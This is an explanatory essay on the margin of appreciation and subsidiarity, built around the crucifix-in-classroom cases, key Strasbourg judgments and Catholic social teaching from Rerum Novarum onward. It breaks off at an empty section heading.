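# Margin of appreciation and subsidiarity: how legal systems divide authority between levels of government

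## Why layered governments need rules about who decides

Most people live under several governments at once. A resident of an Italian town lives under the town, the region, the Italian state, the European Union and a European human rights treaty. A resident of Texas lives under a school district, a county, a state and a federation. Each of these is a level, meaning a body with authority over a territory or group that contains, or lies inside, another such body's. A level's competence is its legal power to decide a given kind of question. Competences overlap, so two levels can each have a fair claim to decide the same matter, and some rule has to determine which one does.

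The two best-known rules about who decides are the margin of appreciation and subsidiarity. The margin of appreciation is the room the European Court of Human Rights leaves a state to judge what a right requires. Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher level should act only where lower levels cannot do the task adequately, and should then help them rather than replace them. Both law and economics offer alternatives to these rules.

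### A classroom wall in Abano Terme

In the 2001–2002 school year, a crucifix hung in every classroom of a state school in Abano Terme, in Italy's Veneto region. Soile Lautsi, whose two sons went there, wanted them to have a secular education. In April 2002 her husband asked the school's governors whether the crucifixes should be removed. The European Court of Human Rights' *Lautsi and Others v. Italy* (2011) lists the many bodies that dealt with the question over the next nine years.

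The governors voted ten to two, with one abstention, to keep the crucifixes. Lautsi challenged them in the administrative court for the Veneto. While her case was pending, the education minister told officials to ensure that school governors kept crucifixes in classrooms, relying on two royal decrees of 1924 and 1928. The town was also involved, because Italian municipalities buy the furniture for primary and middle schools, and the 1928 decree counts the crucifix as classroom equipment. The administrative court asked the Constitutional Court whether the rules on crucifixes were compatible with the secular character of the state. The Constitutional Court declined to rule because it reviews laws, and the decrees were only regulations. The administrative court then decided the case itself, against Lautsi, and in 2006 the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, agreed. Lautsi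 complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where seven judges unanimously found a violation in 2009 and a Grand Chamber of seventeen reversed them in 2011, by fifteen votes to two.

Other bodies could have intervened, and some did. Parliament could have replaced the decrees at any time, but *The Lautsi Legacy* (2022), a socio-legal study from the University of Padova, found that it never had. In 2008 the government repealed the 1924 decree in a general clear-out of old laws, then revived it six months later. The mayor of Mandas, in Sardinia, ordered a cross placed in every public building in town, with a 500-euro fine for noncompliance, and withdrew the order within months. Lombardy passed a regional law for its own premises in 2011. Trieste's town council put crucifixes in its kindergartens in 2018.

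The Strasbourg judgment did not end the argument inside Italy. In 2008 a teacher in Terni began taking the crucifix down before his lessons and hanging it up afterwards. According to the 2021 judgment of the Corte di cassazione, Italy's highest ordinary court, the pupils voted to keep the crucifix up, the head teacher ordered staff to respect the vote, and the school authorities suspended the teacher for thirty days. The court, ruling nineteen years after the governors' vote in Abano Terme, held that Italian law neither requires nor forbids a crucifix in the classroom. According to Nadia Spadaro's comment in Università Bicocca's *Italian Supreme Court of Cassation, Joined Sections, No. 24414/2021, 9 September 2021*, the school community may choose to have one, so long as it looks for a "reasonable accommodation" that meets the dissenters at least part of the way.

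### Four questions

The Italian quarrel runs together four questions, and any rule for dividing authority between levels has to answer them:

1. Who acts first?
2. How closely does another level review that act?
3. Whose ruling prevails in a conflict?
4. Who decides the limits of each level's competence?

European countries disagree even about who should act first. In its survey of national law, the European Court of Human Rights found crucifix rules made by a ministry in Poland, some regional states in Germany and communes in Switzerland. Romania's Supreme Court thought the choice belonged to teachers, pupils and parents. Who acts first matters because most decisions never reach a court. Trieste's kindergarten rule provoked angry newspaper articles but no lawsuit, so the first decision stood without court review.

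Once a case reaches a higher level, the outcome depends heavily on how strictly that level reviews the decision below. A reviewing court can answer the question afresh, or it can ask only whether the lower body's answer falls within an acceptable range. The two Strasbourg rulings on crucifixes in an Abano Terme school reached different results on the same facts and under the same treaty. In 2009 the judges held Italy to a duty of religious neutrality in its schools, while in 2011 the Grand Chamber mainly asked whether Italy had gone as far as indoctrination. The judges also disagreed about how strongly a crucifix affects children, but the strictness of the review explains a good part of the difference between the results.

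Hierarchy only partly settles whose ruling prevails. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against a Bavarian crucifix ordinance in 1995. The Bavarian parliament then enacted the measure again with a procedure for parents who object, so the crucifix remained the default even though the higher level had prevailed on the law. In Italy, two courts of the same level disagreed. The Corte di cassazione held in 2000 that a crucifix in a polling station infringed the secularity of the state, and six years later the Consiglio di Stato held the opposite about classrooms. The Strasbourg judges refused to take sides, reasoning that they had authority over the treaty but not over the Italian principle of secularism.

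That refusal left room for the 2021 ruling. A human rights treaty normally sets a rights floor, a minimum of protection that every lower level must give and may exceed. When the Grand Chamber found no violation, it found that Italy had met that minimum, but it did not forbid Italian judges to ask more of Italian schools. It is harder to say what exceeds the minimum when there are rights on both sides. Judge Christos Rozakis, who voted with the majority in 2011, saw the case as a contest between the parents' right and the interest of a large part of society in displaying its religion. The treaty protects both, so more protection for one may mean less for the other.

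Deciding which authority has competence can take longer than deciding the dispute itself. One example is the case of Cadro, a Swiss commune that decided in September 1984 to hang crucifixes in its classrooms, as described in the record of the Swiss parliament's joint session (Vereinigte Bundesversammlung, *Anbringen von Kruzifixen in Schulzimmern der Gemeinde Cadrò*, 1989). The cantonal government sided with the commune, but the cantonal administrative court sided with Guido Bernasconi, a teacher who had objected. The commune appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, pleading its autonomy in school matters. After an exchange of views between that court and the Federal Council, the national government, the case went to the Federal Council, which ruled for the commune in 1988. Bernasconi appealed to parliament. On 4 October 1989 both chambers met, annulled the government's ruling because the government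 had lacked the competence to give it, and sent the file to the Federal Supreme Court. By then the case had spent more than three years with the wrong authority, and parliament's committee noted that the committee had not examined the merits.

In 1990 the Federal Supreme Court found crucifixes in primary-school classrooms incompatible with the state's religious neutrality, though it thought that an entrance hall or a cafeteria might be different (Pahud de Mortanges, *The Cross in Public Places*). In the Cadro case, parliament could decide which federal body had the authority to rule. But when a state and a treaty system disagree about who decides, there may be no body whose answer both sides accept.

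### The institutions

Two European courts from different organisations are involved in these disputes. The European Court of Human Rights, or Strasbourg court, is part of the Council of Europe, which European states founded in 1949 and which now has 46 members. The court hears complaints that a member state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that protects civil and political rights. According to the Council of Europe, the court has the final say on what the Convention means. Its judgments bind the state concerned but do not strike down national laws, which the state must change itself.

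The Court of Justice sits in Luxembourg and is the highest court of the European Union, a union of 27 states with its own legislature and a large body of shared law. Its job is to make sure that states and EU institutions comply with EU law. Neither court hears appeals from the other. The names are easy to confuse, and the Council of Europe keeps a list on its website under the heading "Do not get confused". For example, the European Council, a meeting of national leaders, is part of the EU and not of the Council of Europe.

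Every EU state also belongs to the Council of Europe, so Italy, for example, answers to both courts. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights draws largely on the Convention, which means the two courts often interpret similar wording. A report quoted by the Council of Europe warned that diverging interpretations could undermine the coherence of European law. A state might then have different obligations under the rulings of the Strasbourg and Luxembourg courts.

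In a federation, a single constitution divides powers between a central government and member states. Switzerland's 26 cantons run their own schools and set their own rules on relations between church and state, but the federal constitution guarantees religious freedom everywhere, so a dispute over a village classroom became a federal case. The United States has a similar structure and a similar dispute. Walsh (2026), in *Ten Commandments in Classrooms*, counted five states with laws that require or authorise displays of the Ten Commandments in public schools. Edison (2026), in *Texas can require Ten Commandments in classrooms, court says*, reported that a federal appeals court had allowed Texas, one of the five, to enforce its law. In both federations a state or commune makes the rule, and federal judges decide whether the federal constitution permits it.

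Unlike the other courts, the International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals rather than states. It began work in 2002 and covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It may take a case only where no state is genuinely dealing with it, a rule called complementarity.

### When a state may limit a right

How much room a lower level has depends partly on the kind of right at stake. An absolute right allows no exceptions. Under the Convention, for example, neither an emergency nor the will of a majority can justify torture. A qualified right can be limited to protect other interests under stated conditions. Article 9, on religion, contains both kinds. Its first paragraph protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and its second allows limits only on the freedom to "manifest" a religion or belief. A state may therefore restrict some religious conduct,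 but it may never punish a person for believing or ceasing to believe. The Swiss constitution makes nearly the same distinction by declaring the essence of each fundamental right inviolable.

Courts test a limit on a qualified right in steps. In *Lautsi*, the Strasbourg judges discussed the case of Dahlab, a teacher whom the Swiss authorities had forbidden to wear an Islamic headscarf while teaching. A court first asks whether there was an interference, meaning that the state restricted the right at all. If there was none, the complaint fails. A ban on religious dress plainly restricts the manifestation of a religion, so the state must then justify the ban, and it loses if it fails at any step. The ban needs a legal basis, so that officials cannot invent restrictions; here domestic law required schools to be neutral between denominations. It also needs a legitimate aim from the list in Article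 9, which includes public safety, health and the rights of others; the authorities wanted to protect the beliefs of pupils and their parents.

The last requirement is proportionality, which means that the limit must go no further than the aim justifies. A court asks whether the measure helps to achieve the aim, whether a milder one would have been enough, and whether the gain is worth the burden on the person affected. In Dahlab's case, the Strasbourg court gave most weight to the children's young age and accepted the ban.

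Most of the disagreement between levels arises at this last step. Judges in Strasbourg can check fairly easily whether a law exists. But informed people disagree about whether a headscarf unsettles six-year-olds in a particular town and how much that should count, and a national authority can plausibly say that it knows the town better. The crucifix case did not follow these steps exactly, because the Grand Chamber decided it mainly under a separate provision that obliges states to "respect" parents' convictions in education. That provision has no list of permitted aims, which gave the judges even more discretion.

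### Six views

The main theories of divided authority look like competitors, but often they answer different questions. Fabbrini (2015), in *The Margin of Appreciation and the Principle of Subsidiarity*, argues that the margin and the EU's version of subsidiarity both allocate the exercise of power where jurisdictions overlap, and yet differ in their legal nature and in the institutions they address. The same caution applies to all six views:

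- The margin of appreciation has an international court defer to states, more on some matters than on others, and mainly concerns how closely one level reviews another.
- Subsidiarity, in Catholic teaching and in EU law, mainly concerns who acts first, and Follesdal, in *Subsidiarity*, reads it as a rebuttable presumption in favour of the more local unit.
- The economic theory of decentralization also concerns who acts first, and favours local provision where people's wants differ from place to place and central provision saves little.
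- Central enforcement of rights holds every member state of a federation to the same minimum, and so mainly concerns whose ruling prevails.
- Rules of turn-taking make a higher court wait until the states have had their chance, which settles who acts first and when the turn passes.
- The view that no level has the last word concerns who decides the limits of competence, and its answer is that no single court does.

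## The margin of appreciation: why the Strasbourg court defers to states

The phrase "margin of appreciation" appears in neither the European Convention on Human Rights nor its preparatory papers. It translates the French *marge d'appréciation*, in which *appréciation* means assessment. Dean Spielmann's *Allowing the Right Margin* describes the doctrine as self-restraint, in which the Strasbourg court has full power to interpret the Convention but chooses not to use all of it. Spielmann was a judge on the court and soon became its president, so his account is a good guide to how the court itself justifies deference.

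### The case for deference

The Convention places the duty to secure rights on states. A complaint reaches Strasbourg only after the applicant has tried the remedies at home, so by then a national authority has usually made a rule and national judges have applied it. The Strasbourg judges review that work rather than redo it. But Spielmann (2013) argues in the speech *Allowing the Right Margin* that the court is subsidiary to national systems for protecting rights, not to the political will of national governments.

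National authorities also know more about their own countries. An international judge can read a file about a school or a clinic, but has no firsthand experience of the dispute behind it. And because the court supervises dozens of states, it cannot examine every detail of every case.

The democratic argument for deference is that voters can remove a legislature but not a Strasbourg judge. The court therefore gives special weight to the national policy-maker on general policy, where people in a democracy may reasonably disagree. McGoldrick's *Affording States a Margin of Appreciation* defends this view but limits it, because the states consented to the treaty, a parliamentary assembly elects the court's judges, and European democracies have committed serious abuses of their own. McGoldrick also stresses that the court enforces only a minimum standard of rights.

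A state's local knowledge is a reason for the court to trust its account of the facts, and the democratic argument supports accepting its choice between values. Neither is a strong reason to defer when the complaint is that the majority has mistreated a minority.

### From emergencies to morals

The doctrine began in cases about emergencies. Article 15 of the Convention lets a state suspend some of its obligations in a war or other public emergency, but only as far as the crisis strictly requires. In the 1950s Greece complained about British measures in Cyprus, then a British colony. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time screened complaints, held in 1958 that the British government should have a "certain measure of discretion" under Article 15. The Commission used the idea again in *Lawless v. Ireland* (decided by the court in 1961), which concerned a man Ireland had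 interned without trial.

In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), a case on emergency powers in Northern Ireland, the court set out the argument in full. It reasoned that a government is responsible for the life of its nation and has direct contact with "the pressing needs of the moment", so it is better placed than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists and what measures would end it. The court called this margin wide but not unlimited. Spielmann dates the court's first express use of the term "margin of appreciation" to this judgment, but the court had already used it in a case about a schoolbook thirteen months earlier.

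The court needed a new argument to extend its deference from emergencies to schoolbooks. In an emergency, the government must act fast and may have intelligence that no court has. The judges in the schoolbook case could read the book themselves and had years to do so, so the argument for deference was instead that they lacked a feel for the country's morals.

### *The Little Red Schoolbook*

Richard Handyside ran a small London publishing firm whose authors included Che Guevara and Fidel Castro. In 1970 he bought the British rights to *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a handbook for pupils by two Danish authors. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), the English edition had 208 pages, 26 of them about sex. It cost thirty pence and was meant for readers aged twelve and over. After newspapers described the contents and people complained,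 police raided the firm on 31 March 1971, the day before publication, and took 1,069 copies. They took 139 more the next day, but missed about 18,800 of the 20,000 printed.

A magistrates' court convicted Handyside under the Obscene Publications Acts, which covered material that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. It fined him £50 in all and ordered the destruction of the books. On appeal, seven experts testified for the prosecution and nine for the defence. The appeal court upheld the conviction. It found much of the book accurate and useful, but objected to a passage that mentioned smoking pot and going to bed with a boyfriend or girlfriend, without warning that either might be illegal, and then told pupils not to feel ashamed of things their parents might disapprove of.

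Handyside complained under Article 10, which protects freedom of expression but allows limits that are "necessary in a democratic society" for certain aims. The Acts gave the restriction a legal basis, and the protection of morals is one of the listed aims. The remaining questions were whether the restriction was necessary and who should judge that. Most members of the Commission thought the Strasbourg court should ask only whether the English judges had acted reasonably, in good faith and within their margin. A minority wanted the court to read the book and apply the Convention to it directly.

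The court took a position between the two. In paragraph 48 it found no uniform European conception of morals in the laws of the member states, and noted that opinions on the subject were changing fast. It reasoned that state authorities, through their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", are in principle better placed than an international judge to say what morals require and whether a penalty is necessary. The judges held that "necessary" means less than "indispensable" but more than "reasonable" or "desirable", so a state must show more than usefulness but need not show that it had no alternative. They concluded that Article 10 leaves a margin both to legislatures and to the courts that apply the law.

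Paragraph 49 limits that concession. The margin "goes hand in hand with a European supervision", which covers both the aim and the necessity of a measure and applies to court decisions as well as statutes. Freedom of expression extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", and any restriction must be proportionate. The Strasbourg judges would therefore look at the whole case, including the book, and decide whether the national authorities had given relevant and sufficient reasons.

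The Strasbourg court held by thirteen votes to one that the United Kingdom had not violated Article 10. It gave particular weight to the age of the readers.

Handyside's best argument was that the book circulated freely in most member states, that nobody prosecuted it in Northern Ireland, and that a Scottish magistrate acquitted a Glasgow bookseller charged over it. The court replied that the Convention permits restrictions but never requires them, so other authorities were free to leave the book alone. That is true, but it does not answer the argument, because if pupils in Copenhagen and Glasgow could do without protection from the book, that is some evidence that pupils in London could too. The court said that local conditions might have differed, but declined to inquire whether they had. Judge Hermann Mosler, the sole dissenter, thought that the variety of approaches within the United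 Kingdom cast doubt on the need for the London measures. The uncensored book came out in Britain in 2014, according to EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook*.

### What widens or narrows the margin

*Handyside* established that a margin exists but gave little guidance on its size. Later judgments supply a list of factors.

The width of the margin depends partly on the right at stake. The margin has little or no role under the bans on torture and slavery. It matters most under Articles 8 to 11, which protect private life, religion, expression and assembly, and allow limits in similar wording. The width also varies within a single article. Spielmann contrasts two British cases under Article 10. The court allowed a wide margin when the authorities refused to license a film that they considered blasphemous. It allowed a narrow one in a case about protecting a journalist's sources, because a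 democracy depends on a free press.

The court also considers how important the matter is to the applicant, and narrows the margin when a case touches a central part of someone's existence or identity. It allows a wider margin when the state's aim is social or economic policy, and usually when the state has to reconcile two people's rights. A country's history may also matter. McGoldrick notes that the court allowed Hungary extra room during its transition to democracy, then less once the transition was secure.

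The remaining factors are moral sensitivity and European consensus, meaning agreement among the laws of the member states. The margin is wider on delicate moral questions and wider still if states disagree about them, but broad agreement narrows it.

The width of the margin affects how much a government has to prove. When the margin is wide, the court sometimes upholds a measure unless it is "manifestly unreasonable", but a narrow margin requires the state to give weighty reasons. The list does not assign a weight to each factor, and in a hard case the factors conflict.

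### Evans and the six embryos

In October 2001 doctors told Natallie Evans that she had pre-cancerous tumours and would lose both ovaries. Before the surgery, she and her partner, whom the court calls J., could create embryos by IVF and freeze them. A nurse explained that under a 1990 Act either of them could withdraw consent at any time until implantation. Evans asked about freezing unfertilised eggs instead, which the clinic did not do. J. assured her they would not split up and that he wanted to be the father of her child. The clinic stored six embryos, and surgeons removed her ovaries two weeks later. The couple separated the following May, and J. asked the clinic to destroy the embryos.

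The European Court of Human Rights' *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2007) lists the factors that determine the width of the margin and applies them. Evans's last chance of a genetically related child was a central part of her existence, which pointed to a narrow margin. But the issue was morally delicate, the science was moving fast, J. had a right not to become a father, and European states had no common rule on when consent becomes irrevocable. The Grand Chamber concluded that the margin was wide. It added that the question was whether Parliament had exceeded its margin in choosing this rule, not whether it could have chosen a different one. The court found no violation by thirteen votes to four.

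Spielmann, who later defended the doctrine, was one of the four dissenters. They accepted that Europe had no consensus and that the 1990 Act was generally sound, but objected that it allowed no exceptions. J. could still have children with someone else, while Evans could no longer have a genetically related child. In their view, a rule that entirely wipes out one side's interest does not balance the two. They warned against deciding such a case on a "simplistic, mechanical basis", in which a lack of consensus leads to a wide margin and a wide margin leads to a finding of no violation.

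The warning has merit because the majority relied on moral sensitivity and the lack of common ground to decide the margin's width. It did not explain why these outweighed the importance of the matter to Evans, which the same judgment treats as a reason for a narrow margin.

### Counting states

Consensus among member states should narrow the margin if a lack of consensus widens it. Three women tested this in the European Court of Human Rights in *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), when Irish law allowed abortion only where the woman's life was at risk. According to Strasbourg Observers (2010), a blog on the court's case law, the judges found that the first applicant could have had an abortion on grounds of health and well-being in about 40 member states, and the second on grounds of well-being in some 35.

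The court agreed that this amounted to a consensus among a substantial majority of states, but it still left Ireland a broad margin. It reasoned that European states do not agree on when life begins, so each may decide how to protect the unborn. Because the court saw the rights of the foetus and the mother as inseparable, it held that a margin on protecting the foetus was also a margin on balancing that protection against the mother's rights. The judges also gave weight to Ireland's long public debate and to a woman's freedom to travel abroad for an abortion. The first two applicants lost by eleven votes to six. The court ruled unanimously for the third, holding that Ireland had to make abortion more accessible to women whose lives were at risk, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Ireland must make access to abortion easier in life threatening situations* (2010) reported.

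The six dissenters objected that a strong consensus existed and that the court had previously almost always let such a consensus narrow the margin. Strasbourg Observers (2011) likewise treated the case as an exception to otherwise clear case law. The disagreement depends on which question one considers. The member states disagree about when life begins, but about 40 of them allow a woman to end a pregnancy for the sake of her health, and they reached that position without first settling when life begins. The court largely decided the case by choosing the first, more abstract question.

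Ireland's government had also attacked the method itself, arguing that a tally of national laws cannot create a right, because rights do not depend on popular will and sometimes need protection against it. This is a good argument, but if a count of states cannot create a right, it is hard to see why a lack of agreement among them should weaken one. *A, B & C v Ireland, Decision of 17 December 2010* (2013) lists related objections from scholars, who say that the court identifies consensus without rigour, that the exercise is subjective, and that it makes the Convention mean whatever states already do.

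The court does not consistently rely on European consensus. In 2002 it required the United Kingdom to recognise the new gender of Christine Goodwin, a transsexual woman, although European states had no common approach. It relied instead on an international trend, citing evidence from countries as distant as Singapore and New Zealand. McGoldrick nevertheless defends the search for consensus on practical grounds. The court depends on national parliaments and judges to carry out its rulings, and they are more likely to accept a new reading of the Convention that most of Europe already follows. This is a reason for caution about when to adopt a new reading, but it is not evidence that the majority of states is right.

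### Two concepts under one name

When the court finds that a state stayed within its margin, it may mean either of two things, which the legal philosopher George Letsas distinguished in a 2006 article. *Rethinking the Two Margins of Appreciation* (2016) starts from his distinction. Under the substantive concept, the margin concerns how far a right extends. Most rights have limits, and the ruling means that the applicant did not have the right she claimed. Under the structural concept, the margin concerns which body should judge. The court leaves the matter to national authorities because they are better placed to judge it, and does not say whether they were correct.

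Evans's case shows why the difference matters. The judgment could mean that the right to respect for private life does not cover using embryos against a former partner's wishes. A national judge applying the Convention would then have no reason to decide otherwise. Or it could mean that the choice belonged to the British Parliament, in which case Evans may have had the stronger claim. The court relied on both the fair balance in the Act and the lack of consensus, so it is unclear which reason decided the case.

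British judges later faced this ambiguity. In *Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the Strasbourg court found that a general ban on assisted suicide fell within the state's margin. McGoldrick recounts that in 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that it was therefore for British courts to decide whether the ban was compatible with the Convention, which makes sense only if the earlier ruling was structural.

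Letsas's larger complaint is that the phrase "margin of appreciation" gives no reason for a ruling. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, he thinks rights bar states from acting on certain kinds of reasons. On that view, a court should ask whether the state was allowed to act on the reason it had, and appealing to a margin lets the court avoid that question.

*Rethinking the Two Margins of Appreciation* accepts that the doctrine has two functions but argues that Letsas distinguished them wrongly. He put politically sensitive cases and cases without consensus under the structural concept, and ordinary limits on rights under the substantive one. Yet the court weighs much the same mix of reasons in both, and only the width of the margin differs. The article instead classifies margins by the type of reason behind them. A "normative" margin rests on the merits, for example because a right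 allows more than one acceptable balance, while a "systemic" margin rests on reasons for letting another body decide, whatever the merits. In *Handyside*, the court's remark about the vital forces of a country is systemic, and its reading of "necessary" is normative.

Only a systemic margin can lead to complete deference. The clearest example is the court's "fourth instance" rule, under which it generally refuses to re-examine how national courts found the facts or interpreted national law.

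The article's position conflicts with Andrew Legg's 2012 book, which defends the doctrine. Legg treats democracy, consensus and expertise as second-order reasons, meaning reasons to give weight to someone else's view of the merits. He argues that the doctrine is not abdication because these reasons influence the court's judgement but never replace it. The fourth-instance cases are hard to reconcile with his account as a description of practice, though he can still reply that the court is free to withhold its deference.

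### Review of how a state decided

A court unsure whether to trust a national decision can look at how the state reached it. Under this process-based review, the Strasbourg judges defer more when a parliament or national court has weighed the right carefully. In *Evans*, they counted it in the state's favour that the 1990 Act followed review by an expert committee, public consultation and long debate.

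The opposite happened in *Hirst v. the United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005). John Hirst, who was serving a life sentence for manslaughter, challenged a law that barred nearly all convicted prisoners from voting. The government argued that Parliament had considered the matter and that European practice varied. The European Court of Human Rights found no evidence that Parliament had weighed the competing interests or assessed whether a blanket ban was proportionate. A cross-party conference had endorsed the ban in 1968, and Parliament had implicitly reaffirmed it when it gave the vote to prisoners awaiting trial, but its members had not substantively debated the ban in light of modern penal policy and human rights. The British judges had not assessed proportionality either, because they thought the matter was for Parliament to decide.

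Besides the poor process, the court objected that the ban applied automatically, whatever the crime or the length of the sentence. It held that such a restriction fell outside any acceptable margin, "however wide that margin might be". The judges ruled by twelve votes to five, with the court's president dissenting, and left the choice of a new rule to Parliament. *Hora v the United Kingdom* (Graham, 2025) reports that the court was still ruling on the United Kingdom's ban two decades later.

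*Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013) also concerned a blanket rule. An animal-protection group wanted to advertise on television, where British law bans political advertising. McGoldrick reports that the court gave considerable weight to the "exacting and pertinent" reviews of the ban by Parliament and the British courts. Both had concluded that the ban was necessary to stop distortion of public debate. The court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight.

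The width of the margin was a poor guide to the result in either case. The state lost *Hirst* even though the court called the margin wide, and won *Animal Defenders* even though all seventeen judges agreed that the margin was narrow because the case concerned speech on matters of public interest. How carefully Parliament had deliberated seems to explain the results better, although one changed vote would have reversed the result in *Animal Defenders*.

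Process-based review gives states a reason to take rights seriously before anyone sues. But a careful debate can still end in an excessive restriction, and a government that knows the test can stage a debate to pass it. The UK Supreme Court has also warned that judging the quality of parliamentary debates could conflict with the Bill of Rights of 1689, which protects proceedings in Parliament from challenge in the courts. McGoldrick argues that the Strasbourg court should check whether there was a real discussion of the rights at stake, without judging its quality. That eases the constitutional problem but makes the test easier to pass with a show of debate.

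### Is the doctrine too unpredictable?

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from inside the court. Judge Martens called references to the margin "unnecessary circumlocutions", and Judge Lucius Caflisch, who voted with the majority in *Hirst*, wrote that a "wide" margin means little except that states have some leeway. Judge Giorgio Malinverni, dissenting in *Lautsi*, observed that the court usually finds a violation when it declares the margin narrow and no violation when it declares the margin wide. If he is right and no rule fixes the width, the court can reach the result it wants by choosing the label. Critics also argue that a right is hardly universal if its content varies from state to state.

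Spielmann replies that the margin has to vary because cases differ, and that proportionality prevents abuse. A state cannot rely on the margin if it restricts a right far more than its aim justifies. He also thinks national judges can do much to secure deference. In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), German courts had weighed a celebrity's privacy against press freedom using the Strasbourg court's criteria, and the Strasbourg court accepted their conclusion. Yet on the same day, in *Axel Springer v. Germany*, it disagreed with German courts about a similar conflict because it found the restrictions on the publisher disproportionate.

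McGoldrick sees the court's task as deciding whether a state's answer falls within a range of defensible ones, and reasonable judges will sometimes disagree about where that range ends. In *Jeunesse v. the Netherlands* (2014), for example, everyone accepted that states have a margin over immigration, but fourteen judges found that the Dutch authorities had given too little weight to a mother's family life, while three thought the court was acting as a first-instance immigration court. A further reply, from Legg's theory, is that if the margin is the weight judges give to democracy, consensus and expertise, they can state how much each counted, and others can criticise their reasoning.

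These replies show that deference can be principled, but they do less to show that it is predictable. Legg describes reasoning that the court could set out, but it did not do so in *Evans*. Still, a government can expect difficulty in Strasbourg if it defends a blanket restriction that its parliament never seriously examined. It would be much harder to predict from the list of factors alone how the court would decide a case like Natallie Evans's.

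## Subsidiarity in Catholic social teaching: smaller communities first, with a duty to help

Subsidiarity concerns which body should make a decision, before any court reviews it. Its most influential statement comes from the Catholic Church, whose version covers families, unions and charities as well as governments. The Church's version also requires the larger body to help the smaller one, a duty that people who quote the principle often leave out.

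### Before the word existed

Two nineteenth-century writers did much to shape the idea of subsidiarity. Wilhelm von Ketteler, a German bishop, argued that the state has only a subsidiary right to educate children, which applies when parents fail. Luigi Taparelli d'Azeglio, an Italian Jesuit, developed a more general theory of how smaller groups fit within larger ones. Moreland (2018), in *The Pre-History of Subsidiarity in Leo XIII*, explains that Taparelli borrowed the term "hypotactic" from Greek grammar, where it describes how subordinate clauses function within a sentence. Taparelli used "hypotactic right" to mean the rights that smaller groups hold while working within larger ones for the common good.

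Moreland relies on the historian Thomas Behr, who notes that the Latin *subsidia* first referred to auxiliary troops waiting in reserve in a Roman legion. In this analogy, the smaller groups support the larger one. Moreland infers that subsidiarity began as an account of good social order, not as a demand to move power downwards.

In the 1820s Taparelli taught the future Pope Leo XIII, who in 1891 issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a papal letter on doctrine) about industrial workers. Leo set out most of the elements of subsidiarity without using the word. He called the family a true society, older than any state, with rights of its own. He held that people have a natural right to form associations, and that a state which forbids them contradicts the principle of its own existence, since associations and states both arise from the human tendency to live in society. He thought the state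 could intervene for peace and good order, but only as far as needed to remedy the problem. He also accepted that the law could prevent associations whose purposes were evidently bad, unlawful or dangerous to the state.

### The formula of 1931

Pope Pius XI stated the principle forty years later in his encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931). He thought individualism had destroyed most of the associations that once stood between the person and the state, and that the state had then taken over their work and was overwhelmed by it.

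Pius conceded that, because conditions had changed, only large associations could now do many things that small ones used to do. But he held that it is gravely wrong for the community to take over work that people can do "by their own initiative and industry", and unjust to assign to a larger association what a smaller one can do. He reasoned that all social activity exists to help the members of society and should "never destroy and absorb them".

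This passage contains both the negative half of the principle, which forbids a larger body to absorb what a smaller one can do, and the positive half, which obliges it to help. The theologian Joseph Komonchak, whom Moreland quotes, says that larger communities must enable and encourage smaller ones to take responsibility for themselves. Robert Sirico of the Acton Institute, an American libertarian organisation, instead argues that the principle is clearly meant to limit the powers of higher bodies. His reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of Pius's letter, which denies that free competition can direct economic life and demands social changes so that every adult workingman earns enough to support a family.

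Pius's test for moving a task upwards is also stricter than many modern versions. Under Follesdal's general definition, the local body keeps a task unless a central one would achieve certain objectives more efficiently or effectively. Under Pius's test, a larger body may not take over a task that the smaller body can do, even if the larger body would do it somewhat better. The EU's treaty rule later combined the two tests. Neither Pius nor his successors specified how badly a smaller body must perform before it counts as unable to do a task.

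### Why a union counts as a level

Pius thought that people who live near one another naturally form towns, and that people who share a trade just as naturally form guilds, so he did not limit the principle to territorial governments. This makes it harder to say which body is smaller. A town lies inside a province, but a railway union and a town overlap without either containing the other, and a parish school may draw pupils from several towns. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli (2015) point out in *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* that subsidiarity cannot by itself settle which groups deserve a place in the order. One has to decide separately whether, for example, care of the sick belongs to families, unions or municipalities.

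The principle applies even to families and clubs because its aim is human flourishing. Pius held that people live in society to develop all their abilities, partly by carrying out the duties of their work. According to him, socialists reasoned that society as a whole should run production because a division of labour produces more goods. He objected that they would sacrifice higher goods, including liberty, to output. Kammer (2013), in *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity*, similarly bases the principle on human dignity, arguing that people are most truly human when they solve problems close to those affected.

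Pius mentioned that a state can do its own work more effectively when it leaves lesser matters to others, but his argument does not rest on this benefit. Even if a ministry could do a village cooperative's work more cheaply, on Pius's account the cooperative's members would lose something if the ministry took over, because they would receive the service without having any part in running it.

### What later popes added

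John XXIII extended the principle above the state. In *Pacem in Terris* (1963), he argued that some problems are too large for any single country and need a worldwide public authority. This authority must relate to states as a state relates to its own citizens and associations. It would create conditions in which states, citizens and associations can do their work, without taking over that work.

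John Paul II applied the principle to the welfare state in *Centesimus Annus* (1991). He accepted that a government may sometimes have to stand in for a weak industry or association, but wanted it to do so as briefly as possible, so that the state did not take over those functions permanently. He also argued that neighbours often understand a person's needs better than a large agency does.

In *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), Benedict XVI described subsidiarity first as a form of assistance, given through the autonomy of intermediate bodies and meant to free the people it helps. He tied it to solidarity, the duty to stand by others. He warned that subsidiarity without solidarity leaves everyone looking after their own, and that solidarity also needs subsidiarity to keep it from becoming a paternalism that demeans the poor.

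The present pope, Leo XIV, also connected his social teaching to *Rerum Novarum*. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed the letter, which is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*.

### A sickness fund in trouble

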